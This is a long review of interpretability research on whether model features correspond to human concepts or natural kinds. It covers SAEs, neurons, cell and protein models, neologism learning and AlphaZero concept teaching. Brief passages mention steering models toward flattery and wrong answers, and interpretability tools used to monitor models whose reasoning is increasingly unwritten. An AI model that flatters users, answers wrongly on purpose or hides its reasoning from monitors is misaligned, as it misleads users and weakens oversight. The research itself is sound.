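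Later work suggests that some of these features are less alien than they first appear. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviews evidence that image networks rely more on complex textures than on shape, and more on local shape than on the shape of the whole object. People can see a sweater's texture, but they usually recognise a sweater in other ways. A feature can therefore be missing from a vocabulary because people do not use it, even though they could learn to. Buckner himself cites a study in which people correctly guessed the labels that networks gave to adversarial images far more often than chance.

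### Whether single units represent human concepts

Freiesleben also doubts that researchers have shown what they often assume, that the units which seem to match human concepts actually represent them. He proposes two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. It must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's contribution to the prediction.

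By these standards, Freiesleben finds the evidence for single units weak. He points out that even the best example units shown in *Network Dissection* overlap with their concepts by no more than 30%. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on particular classes by about 8% on average, but by 50% in one extreme case. Other researchers trained networks in a way that discouraged units from responding to particular classes, and some of these networks became more accurate.

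The overlap figures are weaker evidence against a match with human concepts than they seem. A unit that responds only to the wings of airplanes will overlap poorly with "airplane" but may still match "airplane wing" exactly. The removal results are also hard to interpret. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units would make little difference, but this does not follow from the small effects of other removals. If the units duplicate one another, removing all of them may do a lot of damage even if removing one does almost nothing.

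Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, but probably do not store the human ones in individual units. His evidence comes mostly from image classifiers and concerns single neurons, so it does not settle the question for SAE features, which matched far more biological concepts than neurons did in Simon and Zou's study. But his two conditions also apply to SAE features, and a match with Swiss-Prot meets only the first.

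### Whether clustering can find natural kinds

Clustering algorithms sort cases into groups without labels, much as SAEs find features. The philosophers David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg have argued about whether such groups can be natural kinds, and Mollema (2024) reconstructs their exchange in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". Sterkenburg replied that the important step comes before the algorithm starts, when someone decides how to measure the distance between two cases.

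A small example shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose an algorithm has to sort four patients into two groups.

| Patient | Age | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 37 |
| B | 30 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 37 |
| D | 70 | 40 |

If a difference of one degree counts as much as one year, the ages differ by 40 units and the temperatures by only 3. The algorithm will put A with B and C with D, which separates younger from older patients. If one degree counts as much as 20 years, the temperatures differ by 60 units, and the same algorithm on the same data will put A with C and B with D, which separates patients without fever from those with it.

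Sterkenburg also objected that clustering has no clear standard of success, and cited a proof that no ideal clustering method exists. The proof, by Jon Kleinberg, concerns three reasonable requirements:

- Changing the unit of distance should not change the groups.
- Every possible grouping should be the result for some set of distances.
- Moving members of the same group closer together and different groups further apart should not change the groups.

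No method can meet all three requirements, so a researcher has to give up at least one. This does not make every result arbitrary or useless. For example, an algorithm that always returns two groups fails the second requirement, but that may be harmless if a doctor has good reason to expect two groups.

Watson answered that the choice of distance is part of the method, and that researchers can test whether clusters are stable and generalise to new data. In his restated claim, clustering, or something very like it, is "an essential component of any effort to identify natural kinds". Mollema argues that Sterkenburg asks too much, because an imperfect method can still help scientists get closer to the right categories. He also objects that Watson's phrase "something very much like them" is so broad that almost any way of noticing similarities would make Watson's claim true.

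The restated claim is also much weaker than it first sounds, because an essential component may not be enough on its own. HLRS's short blog post *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* makes this point, suggesting that algorithms construct clusters but somebody else has to identify them with natural kinds. Watson himself says that other methods have to corroborate the clusters, for instance by checking whether patients in different proposed disease subtypes survive for different lengths of time.

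The same goes for SAEs, where the researcher's choice of dictionary size and sparsity influences whether a disease gets one feature or several. An unmatched feature is therefore a candidate for a new category, but its appearance in the dictionary is not enough to establish one.

### Why an accurate classifier may not have found a kind

Supervised learning starts from categories that people have already chosen. Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, warns against inferring that two such categories are natural kinds because a classifier can tell them apart accurately. Ward's example is the dispute over whether male and female brains are distinct types. Ward uses cluster theories of natural kinds to argue that they are not, and that researchers should not confuse supervised classification with scientific classification.

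The accuracy of such classifiers is disputed. Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, point out that the high accuracy reported in a widely publicised study did not carry over to data outside its sample, and that the classifier got the sex of 18% of participants wrong. An accuracy of 82% is still far better than guessing, so a defender of distinct types could reply that the classifier mostly works.

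That reply fails because many weak clues add up. Suppose researchers take 100 independent measurements of each brain, and on each one the averages for men and women differ by 0.2 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap almost completely. A classifier that uses one measurement will be right 54% of the time, while one that combines all 100 will be right 84% of the time.

Yet knowing a person's sex would explain only about 1% of the variation in any single measurement. Someone who learned that a brain was typical of men on ten measurements could predict almost nothing about the other 90. The groups therefore fail Slater's condition that some properties of a kind make the others probable. These numbers are invented, so they do not settle the facts about brains, but the example shows that a classifier can separate two groups accurately even when there is no cluster at all.

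The same caution applies to probes. A successful probe for an ontology term shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the term. But that information may be scattered over hundreds of weak clues, in which case the model need not treat the term's cases as a group. Ward thinks some unsupervised methods may help identify natural kinds if researchers use them cautiously. The dispute between Watson and Sterkenburg ended with a similar view.

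### Criteria that several accounts share

Waiting for philosophers to agree on a theory of natural kinds may be a mistake. In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, Brigandt suggests that the search for a single theory may be futile, and recommends studying each kind together with the aims that lead people to refer to it. A researcher with a feature that matches no human concept can do something similar, because several of the accounts point to the same three criteria.

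One requirement is stability, meaning that the cases a feature picks out should share other properties and continue to share them when the hospital, laboratory or sample changes. Essentialists, Boyd and Slater all require something like this, although Slater lets the scientists in each field decide how much change a category has to survive.

A category should also support new predictions. Hysteria was once an accepted disease and, as Franklin-Hall recounts, doctors believed that not having children caused women to suffer delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath. Scientists abandoned the category after learning that childlessness has no such set of consequences. Any term or feature can likewise fail to support new predictions. The most informative predictions are about properties that played no part in finding the feature, since a feature chosen to fit certain data will fit those data well.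 Dupré does not require natural kinds to support new predictions, but a promiscuous realist can still use this test to decide which categories belong in a scientific vocabulary.

The accounts disagree most about the third criterion, a causal basis. Essentialists and Boyd require one, while Slater does not. Even if Slater is right, knowing the cause helps a researcher judge where a pattern will continue and where it will break down. It also helps the researcher recognise artefacts, which can be stable and predictive. The overshoot in a heart recording, for example, is caused by the mathematics and not by the heart. A feature justifies a new medical term only if its cause lies in the patients, rather than in the SAE, the model or the way a hospital keeps its records.

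Neither the model nor the ontology should therefore take precedence by default. If a feature meets these criteria and no term fits it, there is a good case for adding one. If a term meets them and the model has no matching feature, the model may have failed to represent something real. If a feature and a term both meet the criteria but divide the cases differently, a monist has to choose between them, while a pluralist can keep both and record how they overlap.

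## Testing whether an unmatched feature is real

A feature that fits no term may be a new category, but a researcher must first rule out more ordinary explanations. The list may lack a term that specialists already use, or the feature may come from the SAE or from a quirk of the data. The table gives six possible conclusions about feature 301, the hypothetical feature that fires on hospital notes whose writer seems to doubt a diagnosis.

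| Verdict | What it would mean for feature 301 | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing annotation | Medicine has a term for such doubt, but the list lacks it | A specialist or another database names the pattern |
| Category people lack | The notes form a group that nobody has described | The feature recurs in other models and predicts new facts about patients |
| Fragment | The feature covers some doubtful notes and other features cover the rest | Several features together fit a familiar term |
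| Blend | The feature fires when a note contains both a seizure and doubt | Its direction is close to a sum of simpler ones |
| Data artefact | One hospital's software adds "possible" to every new diagnosis | The pattern disappears at other hospitals |
| Noise | The notes have nothing in common | No description predicts where the feature fires on new notes |

It makes sense to start with the tests that require the least effort. Retraining the SAE can reveal fragments and blends, and comparing the model with a second one can reveal quirks of the first. Telling a data artefact from a new category usually takes evidence from outside the models.

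### Retraining the SAE

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order, so only their random starting values differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They did this once for the directions the features respond to and once for the directions they add to the rebuilt activations. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

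Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of being absent from each other SAE, only about 1% would be absent from all eight. Features must therefore differ a lot in stability, with some appearing in nearly every SAE and others in almost none.

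A feature that does not reappear in a second SAE can still be intelligible, so it isn't necessarily noise. One Pythia feature fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Yet the first feature's description scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72, on a test of telling passages where the feature fires from passages where it does not. Features that more SAEs shared tended to have better descriptions, so stability is some evidence in a feature's favour.

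The overlap between SAEs also depends on how they are trained. Longer training raised it, and larger dictionaries lowered it. Overlap was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2, with L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% of features in both runs. A feature's failure to recur is therefore stronger evidence against it if most other features from the same method do recur.

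### Changing the dictionary size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. They call such features novel, meaning new to the smaller SAE, whether or not people have a word for them. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and is adding it twice. Larger SAEs contained features of both kinds.

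Some of the features that added nothing new were blends. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine features can give each combination its own feature, so that a blue square activates only one. Both sets of features rebuild the activations perfectly, but training favours the larger set because it uses fewer features at a time. A researcher with a list of colours and shapes would find no exact match for any of the nine features, although the list covers everything the model represents.

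Leask and colleagues took blends apart by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A blend is not always a mistake, since this one has a clear name. But if a feature has no name, we may be able to name it by its parts.

Leask and colleagues sorted features by comparing their directions, which is quicker than moving features one at a time. For GPT-2, they treated a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. This test can mistake a blend of existing features for a novel one. An equal mix of two directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the cut-off. An equal mix of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it would look novel even if the smaller SAE had all three parts. Moving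 the feature into the smaller SAE would reveal the mistake, because the error would rise.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is the correct one and recommend trying several. Doing so can also help explain an unmatched feature. A fragment may merge into a broader feature with a familiar name in a smaller dictionary, and a blend may split into separate features at another size.

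### Looking at the model's own neurons

A researcher can also study single neurons without an SAE. In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had believed. They use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit in one of a language model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. When such a neuron fires, it adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. The ESM-2 neurons that matched so few Swiss-Prot concepts were instead entries in the residual stream itself, so the new findings do not contradict that result.

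In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, when a rater scored neurons in a small language model for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14.

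Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron detected "iy" early in training, then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but no vocabulary is likely to have a term for the result.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported more detailed tests on a later Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one, though some had several unrelated roles. A judge model given a neuron's description was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages where the neuron fires.

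A neuron can also seem to have unrelated functions when researchers look only at what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", but an automatic description of when it fires does not mention John. It is therefore worth checking which outputs an unmatched feature promotes before concluding that no term fits.

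In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This figure would not count a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. A neuron with a clear role may still not match a human category exactly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

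In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far the results extend to other models, since Tigges and colleagues' loss figures come from only one. The reply reports measurements on 23 models. To keep the rise in loss at 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons for each word or word piece, and the largest needs 21.5%. But the largest has far more neurons, so it needs about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. An explanation may therefore have to include a great many neurons, even if each one is clear. inneratom-ai does not test Cammarata's 90% figure.

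Neurons cannot simply replace SAE features in the protein and cell models either, because the SAEs for those models read the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream to store more features than it has dimensions, but does not expect this of MLP neurons. If that is right, researchers still need a tool like an SAE to separate the features in the stream. They could then check whether a few MLP neurons add a feature's direction to the stream on the inputs where the feature is active. If they do, the feature is unlikely to be a product of the SAE alone.

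### Comparing independently trained models

A feature that survives retraining may still be peculiar to one model. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) proposes that models become more alike as they improve, even if their designs and types of training data differ. One common measure of similarity takes an input, such as a photograph of a dog, and lists the ten other inputs that each model places closest to it. If seven appear on both lists, the overlap is 0.7.

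Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose an account of what the models have in common:

representation = A × (Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z records which attributes the input has and is the same for every model. M lists the weight a model gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A contains the direction the model uses for each attribute. M and A can differ between models, so two models can represent the same attributes with completely different numbers.

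If this is right, SAE features should agree more across models than the original activations do, because SAEs are designed to recover the attributes. Bangachev and colleagues found that this was often the case, including between image models and text models.

They also found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggests that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. A feature for a rare disease might therefore have no counterpart in a second model simply because the models saw too few examples of the disease.

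These results concern whole sets of features, so they do not show that any particular feature has a counterpart. Bangachev and colleagues also cite work in which the trend for better models to agree more disappears on some measures once researchers allow for the models' width and depth. To test one feature, a researcher can run the same inputs through both models, find the feature in the second model whose activations correlate best with those of the first, and check that the correlation holds on new inputs.

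Agreement between two models is good evidence that a feature is not a quirk of one model, but the feature could still come from an artefact in data that both models share. Suppose that many laboratories break up tissue with an enzyme that switches on stress genes. Two models trained on cells from those laboratories could both learn a feature for this pattern, although it comes from the preparation and may not occur in living tissue. The table uses invented numbers to show what checking for agreement could achieve with 100 unmatched features.

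| Source of the feature | Number at first | Chance of a counterpart in the second model | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real biological pattern | 40 | 80% | 32 (54%) |
| A quirk of the first model | 30 | 10% | 3 (5%) |
| An artefact in the shared data | 30 | 80% | 24 (41%) |

Keeping only the features with a counterpart removes nearly all the quirks, but artefacts then make up a larger share of the remaining features. Models trained on cells that other laboratories prepared in different ways would provide a much better test.

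Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, shows with simulated data that SAE features need not correspond to underlying causes. In the simulation, cell type and batch effects (differences between rounds of measurement) altered hidden biological programs, and the altered variables then produced gene counts. SAE features recovered the counts and the altered variables that directly produced them almost perfectly, but no single feature directly represented the original programs. A second SAE could well find the same altered variables, so agreement between the two would not show that either had found the underlying causes.

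Geneformer and scGPT differ in design, which makes agreement between them more informative. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, switched off features one at a time and recorded which later features changed. The same 1,142 links between pairs of biological processes appeared in both models, 10.6 times as many as expected by chance. But both models learned from tens of millions of single-cell profiles of gene activity, so some of these links could reflect how biologists collect such data.

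### Changing the feature

Kendiukhov distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "causal": that the model uses a feature, and that the feature corresponds to a cause in real cells. Switching off the feature can show the first, but showing the second requires evidence from cells.

In collagen-like proteins, the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position, and Simon and Zou found three ESM-2 features that fire in this rhythm. They tested these features by giving the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later. When they raised the features' activity on the visible glycine alone, the model gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position too. When they instead raised features that respond to glycine in general, only the position where they did so was affected. The label "glycine" would fit both groups of features, even though they affect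 the model's predictions differently.

Such experiments help to rule out noise, but an artefact can also improve a model's predictions. If one hospital's software adds "possible" to every new diagnosis, feature 301 might help the model identify that hospital and predict which tests its doctors will order. Switching the feature off would then make the predictions worse, even though the feature is unrelated to doubt.

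### The unannotated features of two cell models

In Kendiukhov's atlas of Geneformer and scGPT, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one entry in the gene databases. This leaves tens of thousands of features whose status is unclear.

Kendiukhov first tried to interpret the unannotated features in Geneformer by grouping those whose most active genes were similar. Only 2% to 3% formed groups of their own. Some of these groups involved ribosomal proteins or the assembly of mitochondrial complexes. Biologists know both well, so these groups look more like missing annotations than new categories.

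The second was to check whether unannotated features fire together with annotated ones. Between 95% and 98.5% of them belonged to the same modules as annotated features, where a module is a group of features that tend to be active at the same time. Kendiukhov warns of "important limitations" in treating this as evidence of biological meaning. Each layer had only 6 to 12 modules, which together contained 96% to 99.5% of its features. A typical module therefore had hundreds of members, and nearly any feature would share one with something annotated. Features may also fire together for statistical reasons unrelated to biology.

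The atlas also describes 99.8% of Geneformer's features as "novel". It uses this word for features whose directions are not close to any of 50 axes found by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. More than half of these features have database annotations, so many of them represent familiar biology.

The high percentage was also almost inevitable. If the features' directions were all at right angles to one another, at most two could have a similarity above 0.7 to the same axis. No more than 100 of a layer's 4,608 features could then align with the 50 axes, so about 98% would count as novel whatever the model had learned. The real directions are nearly at right angles.

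The number of features is likewise mostly a result of the settings. Geneformer represents each gene with 1,152 numbers per layer, and Kendiukhov gave each SAE four times as many features. Over 18 layers, this allows at most 82,944 features, and 82,525 were active. Kendiukhov concludes that the model represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, more than 70 per dimension. But that total combines all 18 layers, and the same biology may well appear in several of them. Within any one layer, the ratio is the preset 4. Larger SAEs would probably have produced a higher total.

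Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time. Switching off the typical feature affected the genes named in its annotation 2.36 times as much as other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which gives no sign of a specific effect. However, the scGPT test was probably weaker because it used the same placeholder value for every gene's activity.

Results for well-annotated features may not hold for the rest. In the later circuit study, Kendiukhov first chose the best-annotated features. In one set of Geneformer experiments, 52.4% of the links from these features led to features that shared a database term with them. With randomly chosen features, the share fell to 21.5–26.3%. The random features were also annotated, so unannotated features could differ from both groups.

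Evidence from cells is weaker still. In Kendiukhov's tests, turning down a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature for 92 of 100 genes, but the responses matched the known targets of only 3 of 48 transcription factors. The database of known targets is far from complete, so the true number may be higher.

The result depends noticeably on the choice of database. In the circuit study, the pairs of transcription factor and target that Kendiukhov predicted from the links between features were 1.12 times as common as expected in the same database, and 2.06 times as common as expected in a set of experiments that record where transcription factors bind to DNA. Binding does not prove regulation, though, and in two cell lines the links correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall only 0.03 and 0.35 percentage points more often than chance. These results do not show that the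 unannotated features are noise, but no study has yet shown that any of them is a new biological category.

### A cluster that a database had missed

The unlabelled features of ESM-2 include a much easier case. When Simon and Zou grouped features by direction, one cluster had no Swiss-Prot labels. They identified it as a cluster for glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Biologists already knew these enzymes well, so the labels were missing because of a gap in the database's annotations, not because the category was new.

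For most of the proteins on which one of these features fires, Swiss-Prot mentions the enzyme's function in its text but does not mark where the sugar-carrying molecule binds. One protein had marked binding sites, each next to an amino acid where the feature fired. Simon and Zou used this pattern to propose binding sites for the other proteins.

They found another gap in Swiss-Prot's annotations with feature f/436, which responds to the peptidase S1 domain, a part of certain protein-cutting enzymes. The feature fired strongly on a protein that InterPro lists as having this domain but Swiss-Prot does not.

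A feature without a matching label can still be easy to describe. Simon and Zou had Claude write descriptions of 1,200 features and then use them to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. How well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept was almost unrelated to how well its description predicted its activity (a correlation of 0.11).

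InterPro could confirm the peptidase domain because InterPro's record of it did not depend on ESM-2. The proposed sugar-binding sites have no such confirmation, and Simon and Zou say the sites still need validation. A laboratory could change the amino acids at those positions and measure whether the enzyme still binds its sugar.

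## Adding new concepts or reshaping the model's features

Suppose feature 301 fires on hospital notes whose writer seems to doubt a diagnosis, and a researcher has ruled out artefacts and concluded that the feature picks out a real category that has no term. The researcher can coin a word for the category, teach people to recognise it, add a term to the ontology, or train new features that fit the existing terms.

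| Remedy | What it preserves | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Coin a word | The category as the model draws it | Meaning for readers, until somebody explains the word |
| Teach people with examples | Aspects of the category that nobody can put into words | A definition that others can check or store in a database |
| Extend the ontology | The existing terms and the records that use them | Parts of the feature that curators cannot define |
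| Train features to fit the terms | The vocabulary | The model's own way of dividing up cases |

### Whether existing words are enough

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for new words, on the premise that people and models divide up the world differently. If researchers find a neuron that tracks positive and negative sentiment and call it "sentiment", they will tend to assume it matches the human idea. A new name reminds them that it may not. A short name also makes a concept easier to combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

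Instead of coining a new word, people could describe a concept at greater length with existing ones. A doctor, for example, can write "notes whose writer doubts the diagnosis" without a special term for them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but object that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine.

This concession weakens the claim in their title. If a description is always possible, people can understand the concept in existing words, and a new word mainly saves them time. They also acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, so a new word still needs a description or examples. The harder cases are concepts whose every accurate description is too long for a person to follow, such as the patterns spread across whole proteins that Buckner speculates about. A word would let biologists refer to such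 a pattern but would not help them recognise one.

### Training a new word into a model

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to give a language model a new word. A model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for every word or word piece it can read. The method adds one embedding to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and leaves the rest unchanged.

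1. A stronger model answers 700 questions in a particular way, for example in a single sentence. Each question ends with "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap.
2. The new word starts with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". Training adjusts this embedding to make the wanted answers more probable, both in themselves and relative to Gemma's usual answers.
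3. The researchers ask Gemma what the word means. They either request synonyms or put twelve open questions to it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condenses the replies into one description.
4. They replace the new word with a synonym or the description and measure whether Gemma's answers change in the same way.

The score measures how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples a word or description closes. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 2.0 would score (42.9 − 2.0)/(42.9 − 1.2), or 98%. A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

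| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions do worse than the new words on average only because of one concept, the frequent use of "like". Without it, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. These results support the reply that existing words may be enough. But they can't show whether a description would work for a concept that people lack, because all seven concepts were easy to express in plain English, and the researchers produced the examples by asking for them in plain English.

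Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for the plain instruction they had used to create the examples. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for the instruction. When one prompt contained both new words, the child-friendliness score dropped to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues found that combinations worked better on Gemma.

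One of their tests gives better evidence for adding new words. They trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, a concept with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time when it saw five examples instead. For short answers, the examples worked better, at 92% against 74%. They did not compare the new word with a good description, which might also have worked.

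### A word that works for models but not for readers

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people would not expect this effect from its ordinary meaning.

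A label can therefore pass the substitution test without giving readers useful information. It can also pass by exaggerating the concept. The description that scored 127% for wrong answers is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, which produces very wrong answers but is a poor definition of "wrong".

Some of the odd synonyms may come from the method. For the words initialized with the embedding of "single", Gemma's suggestions included "solitary", "lone" and "unique", which seem to reflect the starting word more than flattery or the frequent use of "like". Training the same concept from several starting words would show which synonyms persist.

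A label meant for people needs a second test, in which they see only the label and predict which cases it covers. A researcher who trained a word for feature 301 would also have to check that the word activates the feature, because the word is trained on example notes and could pick up some other pattern they share.

### Translating activations into text

A model can also learn to write descriptions of activations directly. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, but this required a dataset of activations with questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to train without known answers, using two copies of the model being explained. One copy turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other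 tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that this design is used because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so a description of it can't be checked directly. Training instead counts a description as good if the second copy can accurately rebuild the activation from it.

Both copies first practise on summaries of the text that led to each activation. At this stage, they typically recover 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60% to 80%. The descriptions have already helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. They repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

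In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and the team has more misbehaviour to investigate. Lindsey reports that a complete explanation has proved difficult, while translation into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translation tools for some of its monitoring, but they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. The change reflects what the team expects to be useful soon and is not evidence that features cannot be named.

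Free text can express much more than a list of terms. It could describe a note that mentions a seizure but whose writer seems to doubt it, even if no ontology has a term for that combination. The description still uses existing words, so it puts the long-description reply into practice. The 20% to 40% of the variance that the text does not capture may include concepts that are hard to put into words.

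The descriptions also contain false details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and trust claims more when they appear at several neighbouring words. They also edited one description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to match. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, then used the difference between them to alter the model's state. In about half of the attempts, this changed the rhyme the model was about to write. The word "rabbit" in the description therefore corresponded to something the model used.

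The problem with "lack" can arise here too, because the training rewards any text the second copy can decode, whether or not a person can understand it. The researchers counter this by starting from readable summaries and penalising text that drifts too far from ordinary language. Paraphrasing a description provides a further check. If the paraphrase means the same to a reader but the second copy can no longer rebuild the activation from it, the original wording carried information the reader could not see.

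Each description covers a single activation. A term for feature 301 would have to cover a whole category, so to define one, a researcher would still have to compare descriptions from many notes and find what they have in common.

### Teaching people with examples

People can learn a concept from examples before anyone has a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse lines from the same search, and looked for a direction v in its activations such that

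v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation in the selected line and z⁻ the activation in a worse one. Where AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Of the directions that met the condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, because most of its entries are then zero.

They filtered these candidates in two ways. First, they checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in positions typical of the concept, could learn it. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could rebuild it more accurately than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

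Passing the second filter is only indirect evidence that a concept is new to people, because both sets of patterns are AlphaZero's own activations, and a strong player may know an idea that seldom appears in recorded games.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

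| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 of 52 puzzles solved correctly before and 24 after. The fourth player improved by one puzzle.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop move to provoke a pawn advance, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four plans at first and two out of four afterwards. For another concept, giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one.

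The trial had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may simply have been easier. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as giving less weight to material, rather than the particular concepts. There is some reason to suspect this, since training the student networks on one concept also improved their play in unrelated positions. In a larger trial, half the players could study a different concept from the one in their final puzzles.

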